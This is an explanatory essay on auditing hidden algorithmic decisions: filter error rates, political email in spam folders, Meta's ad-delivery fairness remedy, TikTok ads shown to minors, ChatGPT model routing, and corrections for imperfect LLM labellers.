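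An experiment on individual users can't detect how ranking affects them by changing what other people write, because the treatment and control groups read posts by the same writers. If ten years of engagement ranking have made political writing angrier, both groups see the angrier writing, so comparing them doesn't reveal its effect. Milli and colleagues made this point about the Meta experiments.

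An experiment with a few thousand readers also can't change what writers do. Suppose a columnist has a million readers on X, and 500 of them join a study that demotes insults. An insulting column loses at most 0.05% of its audience, so the columnist has no reason to write differently. If X demoted insults for everyone, the same column might lose half its readers, and the columnist would probably notice.

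Stray and colleagues argue that if a whole platform adopted one of their rules, journalists and politicians would adapt to it, and polarization would fall by more than it did in the experiment. They cite earlier research in which creators changed their behaviour in response to a ranker. But writers could also learn to imitate whatever the ranker rewards. The team had planned to promote posts that showed nuance, but dropped the idea because the classifier had mostly learned to recognise long comments. On a platform that used that classifier, writers could have reached more people just by writing longer posts.

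Clementson's commentary doesn't measure how much ranking has changed what people post. To measure that, a platform would have to change the ranking for whole communities whose members mostly read one another, such as speakers of one language, and keep it the same for others. Outsiders with a browser extension can't do this. Even a platform would have only a few dozen such communities to compare, so it could detect only large effects.

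## How can a filter be checked when its removals are invisible?

People can't object to a message that a filter has hidden from them, and the company running the filter also learns little, because an unopened message produces no clicks, replies or complaints. But anyone who finds junk that got through can report it. A filter that learns from its users therefore gets plenty of evidence about the junk it missed and very little about the good messages it hid.

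### Two kinds of error

A false positive is a harmless item that the filter removes. A false negative is a harmful item that it lets through. Suppose a platform has 100,000 posts, of which 200 are harmful, and its filter removes 300.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 120 | 180 (false positives) | 300 |
| Left up | 80 (false negatives) | 99,620 | 99,700 |
| Total | 200 | 99,800 | 100,000 |

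The filter is right about 99,740 of the 100,000 posts, an accuracy of 99.74%. A filter that removed nothing would score 99.8%, because only 200 of the posts are harmful. Accuracy is therefore a poor measure here, and precision and recall are more useful. Precision is the share of removed posts that were harmful (120 of 300, or 40%), and recall is the share of harmful posts that the filter removed (120 of 200, or 60%).

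The Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish "indicators of the accuracy" of their automated moderation, but doesn't define accuracy. In *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) warn that platforms could pick whichever measure makes them look best. Wei et al. argue that accuracy should mean precision and recall, since false positives interfere with freedom of expression and false negatives leave people exposed to illegal content.

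### Sampling, and letting some items through

A platform can estimate precision by having people label a random sample of what the filter removed. Recall is much harder to estimate because it also requires a sample of what the filter let through. In the example, 80 of the 99,700 posts left up are harmful. A random sample of 2,000 would contain one or two of them on average, and about a fifth of such samples would contain none.

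Labelling mistakes can also make the count far too high. If labellers wrongly call 0.5% of harmless posts harmful, they will add about ten posts to a count that should be one or two, though statisticians can correct for this if they know the labellers' error rates. Wei and colleagues recommend using a classifier to sort the posts by how suspicious they look, labelling more of the suspicious ones, and then weighting the posts to correct for the uneven sampling. A poor classifier doesn't bias this estimate, but it saves less labelling.

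Labels work less well for email because only the recipient knows whether a message was welcome. A company can instead deliver a small random share of the messages its filter would have blocked and record what recipients do with them. Suppose a filter blocks ten million messages a day and the company delivers 1,000 of them at random. If 50 recipients reply to the message or save it, roughly 5% of all blocked messages, or 500,000 a day, were probably wanted.

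The estimate is probably too low, because some people will overlook a message they would have wanted. Releasing blocked messages also exposes people to harm. A company could reasonably let through some unwanted newsletters, but not emails designed to steal bank passwords, so the estimate wouldn't cover the most dangerous categories.

### Test messages, appeals and public records

Outsiders can't release blocked messages, but they can send pairs of test messages to accounts they control and see which ones arrive. The messages in each pair differ in one feature, so if the result is consistent over many pairs, that feature caused the difference. But filters also use the sender's record and the recipient's past behaviour, which new test accounts lack.

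Platforms already count appeals, but the results can be a poor guide to how many removals were wrong. Suppose that in the example above, 18 of the 180 people whose harmless posts the filter removed appeal and win, while two people who posted harmful content appeal and lose. Then 90% of appeals succeed and the platform reverses 6% of its removals, but 60% of the removals were wrong. A platform can also reduce the number of successful appeals by making it harder to appeal.

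The DSA Transparency Database, which opened in September 2023, is the largest public record of moderation decisions. Each entry, called a statement of reasons, lists the platform and whether the decision was automated. *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026) describes how platforms choose the type of violation from a fixed list but write some of the explanations themselves. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) notes that the database must exclude personal data. The database also doesn't contain the removed posts, so researchers can count decisions but can't label a sample to find out how many were wrong.

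The database also covers only cases where a platform acted, so it leaves out violating content that filters missed. If one platform reports twice as many hate speech removals as another, it may have more hate speech, a stricter filter or a different way of filling in the form. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) warns that the usefulness of the DSA's transparency tools depends on what platforms choose to report.

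### Political email in the 2020 election

The database doesn't cover email, so outsiders have had to study spam filters with test accounts. In the best-known study, *A Peek into the Political Biases in Email Spam Filtering Algorithms* (Iqbal, Khan and colleagues, 2022), researchers from North Carolina State University created 102 accounts on Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo and signed them up for emails from 236 candidates in the 2020 US elections. The accounts received 318,108 emails between July and November.

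The researchers left all the mail untouched in 22 accounts on each service. In these accounts, Gmail sent 67.6% of Republican emails to spam but only 8.2% of Democratic ones. A Republican email was about eight times as likely to end up in spam, a difference of 59 percentage points. Axios' *Gmail filters more likely to weed out GOP emails* (2022) understated this gap when it reported that Gmail was "more than 50% more likely" to mark a Republican email as spam. Outlook and Yahoo filtered Democratic emails more often. Outlook sent 95.8% of them to spam, compared with 75.4% of Republican ones, and Yahoo's rate was 14.2 percentage points higher for Democrats.

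The researchers couldn't make both parties send the same emails, so they matched emails with similar features, such as length, number of links and use of capitals. In separate comparisons, they matched emails on similar topics. The gap in Gmail shrank in some comparisons but always stayed above 40 percentage points.

Matching accounts only for features the researchers measured. They had no data on how each campaign built its mailing list or how often other recipients reported its emails. They wrote that they had no reason to believe the companies had created the biases deliberately, and that the filters might have learned from voters who marked campaign emails as spam.

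The researchers also tested what happened when users acted on their mail, using four accounts on each service for each type of action. Opening every email made almost no difference, but moving emails between folders had a strong effect on Gmail.

| What the researchers did in Gmail | Democratic emails sent to spam | Republican emails sent to spam |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.2% | 67.6% |
| Repeatedly moved all spam to the inbox | 0% | 5.3% |
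| Repeatedly moved all inbox mail to spam | 54.2% | 83.9% |

Someone who moved campaign emails from Gmail's spam folder to the inbox would therefore soon have received nearly all later ones in the inbox. Doing the same in Outlook or Yahoo made little difference. But Iqbal and colleagues point out that people rarely open their spam folders, so the untouched accounts may better reflect what many people receive.

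The study measured how often each service filtered each party's emails, not how often it was wrong to do so. Google defines spam as whatever the user doesn't want, and people often regret signing up for emails, so the accounts' subscriptions to all the candidates don't show that the emails were wanted. If one party's emails annoyed its subscribers more, a filter with equal error rates for both parties would still have sent more of that party's emails to spam.

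### Complaints and court cases

The Republican National Committee (RNC) sued Google in October 2022, accusing it of suppressing the party's emails before the midterm elections, which Google denied (Colvin and Liedtke, 2022, *Is Google sending Republican fundraising emails to your spam folder?*). The RNC relied heavily on the North Carolina study. The researchers objected to how the party had interpreted their work (Goldman, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Deletes RNC’s Lawsuit Over Gmail’s Spam Filter*). The RNC also alleged that Gmail had diverted its emails for a short period each month, and that this stopped once the party sued.

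A district judge dismissed the case, calling the party's claims "pure speculation", and the Federal Election Commission rejected a separate complaint, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Google just made it easier for campaigns to send you fundraising emails* (2026). The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal in *Republican National Committee v. Google Inc* (2026). It reasoned that the RNC wasn't a Gmail user, that Google filters email as a service to the people who receive it, and that the alleged diversions had already ended. The court also worried that making Google liable could discourage useful spam filtering. It didn't decide whether the filter had treated the political parties differently.

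The dispute had meanwhile moved on to donation links. Most Republican campaigns collect donations through the platform WinRed, and most Democratic ones through ActBlue. In the summer of 2025, Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm, sent emails that were identical except for the donation link. According to the conservative news site Townhall, Gmail put the WinRed version in spam with a warning and delivered the ActBlue version to the inbox.

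Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), took up the accusation that August. His letter to Google's parent company, *Potential FTC Act Violations Related to Partisan Administration of Gmail* (2025), cited press reports that Gmail was blocking Republican emails but not similar Democratic ones. He warned that this might be an unfair or deceptive practice and could lead to an investigation, though Axios' *Scoop* (2025) noted that he wasn't announcing one. In a statement quoted by Townhall (2026), Google replied that "Gmail spam filters are not politically biased" and apply the same signals to all senders, such as whether users mark an email as spam.

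Krebs (2025), a journalist who covers online security, offered another explanation. Anti-spam companies set up email addresses called spam traps, which no real person uses, to catch senders who buy or scrape mailing lists. One such company found that WinRed emails hit its traps nearly four times as often as ActBlue emails in the last week of July 2025. These were total hits, so one side sending more email could explain part of the gap.

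The results with swapped links are consistent with the spam-trap explanation. A filter that distrusts WinRed links because of careless senders would block the WinRed version of an email without using any information about political parties. Targeted Victory's test therefore showed that the link mattered, but not that Google was targeting Republicans. Such a filter would still send a Republican candidate's emails to spam because of what other WinRed users do, even if the candidate had built the mailing list carefully.

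Barrabi (2026) reports in *Email spam filters cost GOP fundraisers estimated $117M in donations last year* that Google stopped using a popular spam blocklist on 15 September 2025 because it was wrongly flagging emails, which suggests that some of the blocked emails were false positives. Barrabi also reports that two university researchers, Cameron Ellis and Lars Powell, estimated that filtering by Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo cost Republicans 142,126 first-time donations in 2025, worth $117 million. That is over $800 per missing donation. The estimate also depends on what donations would have been without the filtering, which nobody could observe.

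In March 2026 a group called Inbox.GOP reviewed more than 12,000 emails and reported a bias against Republicans. Its test accounts treated both parties' emails alike, so differences in how those accounts behaved could not have caused the bias, but differences in the senders' reputations could have.

Google then let any political campaign register as a verified sender from 8 September 2026. Verified campaigns' emails bypass Gmail's spam filter as long as the campaigns follow its policies. According to *Google to Let Political Campaigns Bypass Gmail's Spam Filters* (Greenwood, 2026), campaigns must pass identity checks and have no more than 0.3% of their emails marked as spam by users over 14 days. Some Republicans welcomed the change, while the Democratic strategist Kenneth Pennington predicted a flood of unwanted email.

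The programme could provide some of the missing evidence, because once emails reach the inbox, Google can see how often users reject each party's messages. But campaigns choose whether to join, and those that join have a reason to make their emails less annoying. The results will therefore be weaker evidence about Gmail's earlier decisions than a random release of blocked emails would have been.

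### Error rates of moderation filters

Many websites buy their moderation filters from large technology companies. A site sends a comment to the service, receives a score for how likely the comment is to be hateful, and decides what to do with it. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested five such services in 2024 on collections of text that people had already labelled.

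On one collection of long comments, Google's service wrongly flagged 58.4% of the harmless ones and missed only 1.8% of the hateful ones. Perspective, from Google's sister company Jigsaw, wrongly flagged 3.3% and missed 20.9%. All the services had more trouble with hate speech that avoids slurs. On ToxiGen, a partly machine-written collection of such statements, Perspective missed 75.4%.

The next table compares groups on ToxiGen. It gives the chance that a service scores a random hateful statement higher than a random harmless one, so guessing would get 50%. For each group, half of the statements came from that group's data and half from the whole collection.

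| Group mentioned | Amazon | Google | Microsoft | OpenAI | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 86% | 76% | 71% | 82% | 90% |
| Black people | 68% | 66% | 66% | 87% | 75% |
| Jewish people | 77% | 49% | 64% | 86% | 81% |
| LGBTQIA+ people | 69% | 57% | 49% | 86% | 73% |
| Disabled people | 80% | 41% | 68% | 93% | 82% |

Google's service flagged 385 of 400 statements about Jewish people, although half of the 400 were harmless. It must therefore have wrongly flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones, a false positive rate of at least 92.5%.

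The statements for some groups may be harder to classify than those for others, so the researchers also swapped single words and compared the scores of sentences such as "Being gay is great" and "Being straight is great". Across the services, "gay" raised the hate score by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. Only one word changed, so this is better evidence of bias than the table.

Half of the texts in each collection were hateful, which makes the filters look more precise than they would be on a real site. Amazon's service did best on the long comments, wrongly flagging 7.5% of the harmless ones and missing 8.1% of the hateful ones. If 200 of 100,000 comments were hateful, a filter with those error rates would catch 184 of them but also flag about 7,500 harmless ones, so only 2.4% of the comments it flagged would be hateful. A site could raise the score needed for removal, but it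 would then miss more hate speech.

Newer filters use language models that read a written policy, and some platforms are replacing Perspective with them. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested eight models on 300 posts containing one of three slurs that members of the targeted groups sometimes use with pride or affection. People from those groups labelled each post as reclaimed or derogatory. The models' agreement with these labels ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was lowest for the slur against Black people, on which nearly every model did worse than chance. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use as harmful, although its developers built it mainly to check chatbot conversations, not social media posts.

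The task was harder for the filters than for the labellers, who were told to suppose that the author belonged to the group. A filter given only the text lacks this information. Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the instructions helped some models and hurt others. The model ShieldGemma improved most, but it mostly became more lenient towards both kinds of post, so it risked missing more real abuse. Most of the models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

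### Demotion

Email services can demote a message as well as remove it. Gmail, for example, puts some emails under "Promotions" instead of the primary inbox. In a four-month test with one account signed up for political emails, The Markup (2020) found that 63% of Pete Buttigieg's campaign emails reached the primary inbox, compared with less than 1% of campaign emails from sitting members of the House of Representatives in battleground states. A single account can't show what most users received, but The Markup could easily see where each email went.

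Social media feeds have no such folder. Someone who suspects a platform has deleted their post can open the link from another account and check whether it's gone. If the platform has demoted the post instead, the link still works, and they can only compare the number of views with the number they expected.

That comparison takes a lot of data. Suppose an author's posts average 1,000 views with a standard deviation of 1,000, and the platform cuts their reach by 20%. The author would need about 390 posts from before the cut and 390 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting it, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Someone who posts once a day would need more than two years of posts, and over that time their audience, their writing and the ranker would all have changed.

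It's also less clear what counts as demotion. A moderator may have lowered the post's score for breaking a rule, or the ranker may have predicted that few people would like it. The author sees the same low number of views in both cases. The DSA requires platforms to explain a demotion if they imposed it because the post broke the law or the platform's rules, but an author who receives no explanation can't tell whether the platform violated this requirement or the post was just unpopular.

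The platform itself can easily measure the effect by exempting a random 1% of the posts it would have demoted and comparing their views with those of the rest. If people then label a sample of the exempted posts, the platform can also estimate how many didn't deserve demotion.

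## How is the routing of adverts and chatbot requests checked?

Someone who never sees a job advert has little reason to complain because they don't know what they missed, as with an email that went to the spam folder. But outsiders can check the routing of adverts more easily than they can check a filter, because anyone can buy an advert and platforms tell advertisers a good deal about who saw it.

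The advertiser starts by choosing an audience, such as all adults in one state. This step is targeting. The platform then decides which members of that audience will see the advert, and this step is delivery. Each time a user on Facebook or Instagram could see an advert, Meta runs an auction among the adverts whose audience includes that user. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula:

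total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score.

The estimated action rate is the predicted probability that this user will do what the advertiser wants, such as clicking on the advert. The advert with the highest total value wins.

Suppose an advertiser bids $2 per click on a job advert, and the platform predicts a 2% chance that a certain man will click and a 1% chance that a certain woman will. Leaving the advert's quality aside, it is worth 4 cents in the man's auction and 2 cents in the woman's. If the best rival advert is worth 3 cents in both, only the man sees the job advert. Rivals vary between auctions, so in practice the advert would reach some women, but a small difference in predictions can still produce a large difference in who sees it.

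### Two adverts for the same audience

Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, worked out how to measure delivery separately from targeting. They ran adverts on Facebook at the same time, with the same target audience and budget but different text and pictures, and compared the people who saw them. Targeting, budget and time of day therefore can't explain differences in who saw each advert.

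The audience for bodybuilding adverts was over 80% male, and the audience for cosmetics adverts was over 90% female. The researchers then advertised real job openings. In the most extreme cases, the audience was 90% male and 72% white for lumber jobs, 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs, and 75% Black for jobs at taxi companies. These gaps are far too large to be chance. If two adverts reach 2,000 people each, a gap of about four percentage points is enough to count as a real difference under the researchers' test, which allowed a 1% risk of a false alarm.

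Facebook reports the region of the people who see an advert, but not their race. Researchers used North Carolina's public voter records, which list race, to build an audience whose white members all lived in one set of regions and whose Black members all lived in another. They could then use the regional figures to estimate how many people of each race had seen the advert. They also built a second audience with the regions swapped, to check that geography wasn't causing the result.

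A skew could still come from users. If men click on an advert more often in its first hour, the platform may learn to show it to more men. To rule this out, Ali and colleagues made stereotypically male and female pictures more than 98% transparent, so that people saw only a white square. Facebook still delivered the male and female versions differently. Users can't have reacted to pictures they couldn't see, so Facebook's software had probably classified the images.

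An advert's budget can also skew who sees it. The same advert reached an audience that was over 55% male with a very small budget and under 45% male with a large one. This fits the theory that women cost more to reach, so advertisers with little to spend lose the auctions to show them adverts. An auditor who gave two adverts different budgets could wrongly attribute the resulting skew to their content.

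The study covered only the researchers' own adverts, so it can't show how skewed job adverts are in general. The skew also doesn't prove that the predictions were wrong, since men may be more likely to click on adverts for lumber jobs. Under a standard of equal treatment, the skew is a fault even if the predictions were right. Skewed delivery is also a nuisance for advertisers. *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (2025) deals with companies that test two adverts against each other and find that each reached a different audience, which makes it hard to tell which advert was better.

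### A numerical target for Meta

In June 2022 the US government sued Meta, alleging that its targeting tools and its delivery of housing adverts broke the Fair Housing Act. Meta denied liability but settled the same month. It paid the maximum legal penalty, $115,054, and agreed to build a Variance Reduction System (VRS) to bring the mix of people who see a housing advert closer to the mix of people who could have seen it.

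The US Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) defines the second group, the eligible audience, as everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen an advert of any kind on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. Each person counts in proportion to the number of adverts they saw. For each advert, the gap is

variance = ½ × Σ<sub>g</sub> |eligible share of group *g* − delivered share of group *g*|.

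Suppose the eligible audience is 15% Black, 20% Hispanic, 55% white and 10% other, and the advert's exposures are 25%, 18%, 47% and 10%. The differences are 10, 2, 8 and 0 points, and the variance is half their sum, or 10%. Meta would have to move 10 of every 100 exposures between groups to match the eligible audience.

The system measures this gap while an advert is running and raises or lowers the advertiser's bids to shrink it. It doesn't receive any individual's sex or race. The aggregate figures for sex come from users' profiles, and Meta estimates race from surnames and postcodes, with random noise added to protect privacy.

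Meta and the Justice Department then agreed on what share of housing adverts had to stay within a variance of 10% and what share within 5%. The table gives these targets and the results for May to August 2024, from *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) by Guidehouse, the consulting firm that was the outside reviewer.

| Variance | Target, adverts with at least 300 exposures | Result | Target, adverts with over 1,000 exposures | Result |
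|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, within 10% | 90.2% | 93.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, within 5% | 78.3% | 86.3% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Race, within 10% | 80.1% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Race, within 5% | 56.8% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Few background outputs have had to meet a numerical standard like this one, with someone outside the company checking the figures. But Meta proposed and paid the reviewer, Guidehouse, subject to the Justice Department's consent. Guidehouse recalculated the results from totals that Meta supplied for each advert, and its figures matched Meta's exactly, which confirms Meta's arithmetic but not the accuracy of the totals.

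Guidehouse had no user-level data, so it built an artificial dataset to test the method. The results depended on how probable a user's estimated race must be before Meta counts it. Meta sets this threshold at 50%, which Guidehouse called reasonable. Guidehouse also found that some of Meta's samples of the eligible audience were too small and that the calculation left out some exposures, but these problems together were not large enough to explain the margin by which Meta had beaten its targets.

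### Testing the remedy from outside

Imana and colleagues tested the VRS without Meta's help by running the same advert twice, once with the system and once without. Meta applies the VRS to any advert the advertiser declares to be about housing, so the researchers took adverts for things like golf and hair products and declared one copy of each as housing. They ran 36 pairs, half to measure race and half to measure sex, and spent $20 on each advert.

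The estimated variance for race was above 10% in all 18 adverts without the system and below 10% in all 18 with it. For sex, it was already below 5% in 15 of the 18 adverts without the system.

The result for race is weaker than it looks because the researchers couldn't see the racial make-up of the eligible audience. They estimated it by averaging the audiences of the adverts that had run with the VRS, and those audiences were bound to be fairly close to their own average. The test shows that the system gives different adverts similar audiences, but not that these audiences match the eligible one.

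The comparison also found that adverts with the system reached 9.8% fewer people on average and cost 12% more per person reached. The official reports didn't cover this because the reviewer received no data on prices. In four of the six pairs for the hair product, both groups being compared saw less of the advert. Imana and colleagues call this "leveling down" and argue that it isn't inevitable. When they split an advert's budget instead, the advert reached more people in every group than it did with the VRS, and cost less.

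The researchers also found gaps in the standard. It counts exposures rather than people, so an advert that 100 men see once and one woman sees 100 times would have a variance of zero if the eligible audience were half male. It also gives every advert the same weight, whether it has a thousand exposures or a million. Using a sample of political adverts from 2024, the researchers calculated that the largest 19% had 78.9% of all exposures. Meta could therefore have met the 81% target for race without changing who saw those large adverts. The researchers have no evidence that it did this, but the reviewer's reports wouldn't necessarily have revealed it.

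Meta said in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) that it would extend the system to job and credit adverts, which the settlement didn't require. Imana and colleagues found that the system had little effect on those adverts. Their hair-product advert reached an audience that was 60–65% Black without the system, 43–44% when declared as a housing advert, and 55–60% when declared as a job or credit advert. These results come from a single advert, but the pattern was the same for all three audiences it was shown to.

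According to the US Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*, court oversight ends on 27 June 2026. The settlement doesn't require Meta to keep the system or pay a reviewer after that date. Anyone with an advertising account could check whether the system still works by repeating the paired test, which costs $40 a pair.

### Adverts shown to minors on TikTok

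Paired adverts show which users see a given advert. To check a rule that protects a certain kind of user, an auditor has to create test users and record which adverts they see. The DSA forbids platforms to show minors adverts based on profiling, which is automated analysis of personal data to infer things like a person's interests. In *The DSA's Blind Spot*, Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026) used pairs of sock puppet accounts in Germany to test whether TikTok complied. The accounts in each pair had the same sex and interest, but one gave an age of 16 or 17 and the other 20 or 21.

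For ten days in December 2025, each account spent an hour a day on TikTok, watching, liking and saving every video about its interest and skipping the rest. A vision-language model, which can interpret pictures as well as text, then used three frames from each video to classify whether it was an advert and what it was about. On 113 videos that two of the researchers labelled by hand, the model identified the type of advert correctly about 90% of the time. It did badly on politics, so the researchers dropped the politics pair and kept the other three.

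The DSA's definition of an advert covers only content that the platform itself is paid to promote. If a cosmetics brand pays an influencer to praise a lipstick, the video falls outside the definition. The table therefore separates adverts that meet this definition from those that don't, and shows how many of the adverts each account saw were about that account's interest.

| Account | Adverts TikTok was paid to show | Other commercial videos |
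|---|---|---|
| Beauty, age 16 | 1 of 21 | 136 of 148 |
| Beauty, age 21 | 2 of 6 | 154 of 240 |
| Fitness, age 17 | none shown | 40 of 45 |
| Fitness, age 20 | 58 of 301 | 214 of 233 |
| Gaming, age 16 | 3 of 7 | 41 of 44 |
| Gaming, age 21 | 49 of 208 | 82 of 93 |

TikTok showed the adult fitness and gaming accounts hundreds of paid adverts and the minors' equivalents almost none. Solarova and colleagues conclude that TikTok complies with the ban, but the three minors' accounts were shown only 28 paid adverts in total, too few to rule out profiling. The researchers' test found the gaming account's 3 out of 7 significant, though they rightly give this little weight. An exact test, which suits such small numbers better, gives a probability of about 8% for a result like this if there were no profiling.

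Most of the other commercial videos were not labelled as advertising. The researchers measured profiling by taking the share of an account's adverts that matched its interest and subtracting the share on the same topic among adverts shown to other accounts of the same age. For the 16-year-old interested in beauty, the gap was 91.9% − 5.6%, or 86.3 percentage points. All three minors had gaps of more than 80 points, compared with 10 to 16 points for the paid adverts shown to adults.

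These large gaps don't show that TikTok singles out commercial videos. The accounts liked every video about their topic, so TikTok probably filled their feeds with it. If 90% of the videos in a feed are about beauty, roughly 90% of the commercial ones will be too, even if the ranker ignores whether a video is selling something. Calculating the same gap for videos that weren't adverts would test this. The distinction may not matter much to a parent, since a girl who likes make-up videos still gets many unlabelled adverts for make-up.

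### Which model answers?

Chatbot companies route requests between models that differ in cost, ability and caution. OpenAI added a model router to ChatGPT in August 2025, along with its GPT-5 models. dev.ua's *OpenAI is removing the automatic model selection system in ChatGPT* explains that the router analysed each question and chose either a fast, cheap model or a slower, more expensive reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before answering. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that use of reasoning models had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers. These figures show that the router greatly changed which models people used, but they don't measure whether it chose the right questions to send to the reasoning model.

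That September OpenAI began to route some messages for safety as well. The Decoder reports that OpenAI had first planned to do this when a user showed signs of "acute distress". But Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, described a wider rule in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025). He said that the system might switch models when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics", that the switch applied to single messages, and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. He didn't say how many messages the system rerouted or how often it made mistakes.

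Users who didn't ask which model was answering had little chance of noticing a switch. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* describes paying customers' anger at getting answers from a model other than the one they had chosen. *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, self-published by a user called lex-au (2025), was the main outside test. It reported that some messages had gone to a model called "gpt-5-chat-safety", which OpenAI hadn't documented. One person's chats can show that such rerouting happened, but not how common it was.

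OpenAI kept changing the system. By October, according to its *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025), sensitive messages from people who hadn't chosen a reasoning model went to GPT-5 Instant, a fast model, so that help would arrive sooner. In December OpenAI removed automatic switching to reasoning models for users on the free plan and on Go, its cheapest paid plan, but kept it for Plus and Pro subscribers. The company said that free and Go users preferred the standard chat. Gizmodo attributed the change to cost-cutting in its headline, *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. The change also ended the rerouting of distressed users on those plans. OpenAI justified this by saying that the new default model, GPT-5.2 Instant, did better on safety tests.

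In 2026 the default model matters more to most users than the router does. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 Instant became the default for all ChatGPT users in May. A single default is easier to audit than a router because the auditor knows which model gave the answer, as long as the company doesn't run several models under one name.

### Testing a router with matched prompts

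Auditors can test routers with pairs too, as they do with adverts. An auditor sends pairs of requests that differ in one feature and compares where they go. To find out whether a router sends people with clumsy English to the cheaper model, the auditor could write 200 questions, each in a fluent and a clumsy version. Each version needs a new chat, because earlier messages may affect the routing, and the auditor should send both versions of a question at about the same time in case the company changes the router.

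Suppose that, out of 200 pairs, both versions go to the same model in 150, only the clumsy version goes to the cheap model in 38, and only the fluent version does in 12. If the quality of the English made no difference, the 50 pairs sent to different models should divide about evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 38 to 12 would happen by chance less than once in 1,000 tries. The clumsy versions go to the cheap model 26 more times than the fluent ones, a difference of 13 percentage points.

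The auditor has to know which model answered, and asking ChatGPT may not reveal this. If the router chooses a model for each message, the question "Which model are you?" could go to a different model from the one that wrote the previous answer. Response times and writing style offer some evidence, and the auditor can compare them with those of answers from manually selected models.

A difference in routing doesn't necessarily mean a difference in quality. Auditors can test this more easily than people who study feeds, because they can often find out what the other model would have answered. If the service lets users choose a model, the auditor can send the same question to both models and have someone grade the answers without knowing which model wrote each one. This works less well for safety routing, which overrides the user's choice on the messages the auditor wants to study.

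A safety router also needs a test for each kind of error, since it can miss people in distress and reroute people who are fine. Suppose one message in 1,000 shows acute distress, and the router catches 90% of these but also reroutes 1% of the others. Out of 100,000 messages, it would correctly reroute 90 and wrongly reroute 999. Over nine in ten of the rerouted users would have reason to complain, even though the router caught most of those in distress. User complaints therefore can't show whether the router is worth having. An auditor would need to test it on a sample of messages labelled by clinicians and compare the two models' answers.

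### Which sources an AI search tool chooses

An AI search tool selects which web pages to use when it writes an answer. The reader sees the answer and a few links, but not the pages the tool left out. The selection could be biased even if every sentence is accurate and every link works.

Google often shows an AI-written answer and ordinary search results for the same query, which makes the ordinary results a convenient baseline. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* found that many of the sites cited in the answers aren't on the first page of ordinary results, so the tool isn't just summarising that page. But the comparison can't show why a site is missing from an answer. The tool may never have found it, or may have read it and left it out.

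Auditors who count citations also have to allow for the length of the two lists. Suppose each first page lists ten sites and an AI tool cites five of them at random in each answer. A newspaper that appears on 20% of first pages would then appear in only 10% of answers, even though the tool has no bias against it. It is safer to compare the newspaper's share of all citations with its share of all first-page results, which in this example are both 2%.

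The same query can also return different sources on different days, so the auditor has to repeat it to measure that variation before using matched questions to test for bias. If "Is this medicine safe?" and "Is this medicine dangerous?" lead to different sources more often than the same question asked twice does, the wording is affecting which evidence people see.

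## Can AI models read what humans do not?

In most of the audits described so far, someone had to decide what each item was, such as a hostile post, a cooking video or an unlabelled advert. Language models now do much of this labelling. They can also summarise millions of chatbot conversations and group similar ones, so that people read descriptions of the groups instead of the conversations. The models make mistakes in both tasks, and an auditor has to know how those mistakes affect the final result.

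### Correcting for an imperfect labeller

Two numbers describe a labeller's mistakes. Sensitivity, which is another name for recall, is the share of harmful items that it labels harmful. Specificity is the share of harmless items that it labels harmless. An auditor who knows both can work back from the observed rate to the true one:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

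Suppose a model with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 8% of the posts in a feed as harmful. The true rate of harmful posts is (0.08 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05), or about 3.5%. Out of 1,000 posts, about 35 are harmful, and the model flags 32 of them. It also flags 48 of the 965 harmless posts, so about 60% of its flags are false.

The formula comes from a 1978 paper on medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models and shows that uncorrected rates overstate rare things and understate common ones. For the model in the example, the uncorrected rate goes from too high to too low when the true rate passes one in three.

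The auditor has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from items that people have also labelled, which adds uncertainty that more machine labels can't remove. If the specificity of 0.95 came from 200 harmless posts, the error bar on the 3.5% estimate would run from about 0% to 7%, even if the model labelled a billion posts. With 2,000 harmless posts, it would run from 2.4% to 4.6%.

Pinterest has used a language model in this way every day for over a year. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company estimates the share of views that go to rule-breaking content. Pinterest draws a weighted sample like the one Wei and colleagues recommend for checking filters, favouring widely seen posts as well as risky-looking ones, and the model labels it. The resulting rates correlate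 only weakly with confirmed user reports, so they reveal problems that users don't report.

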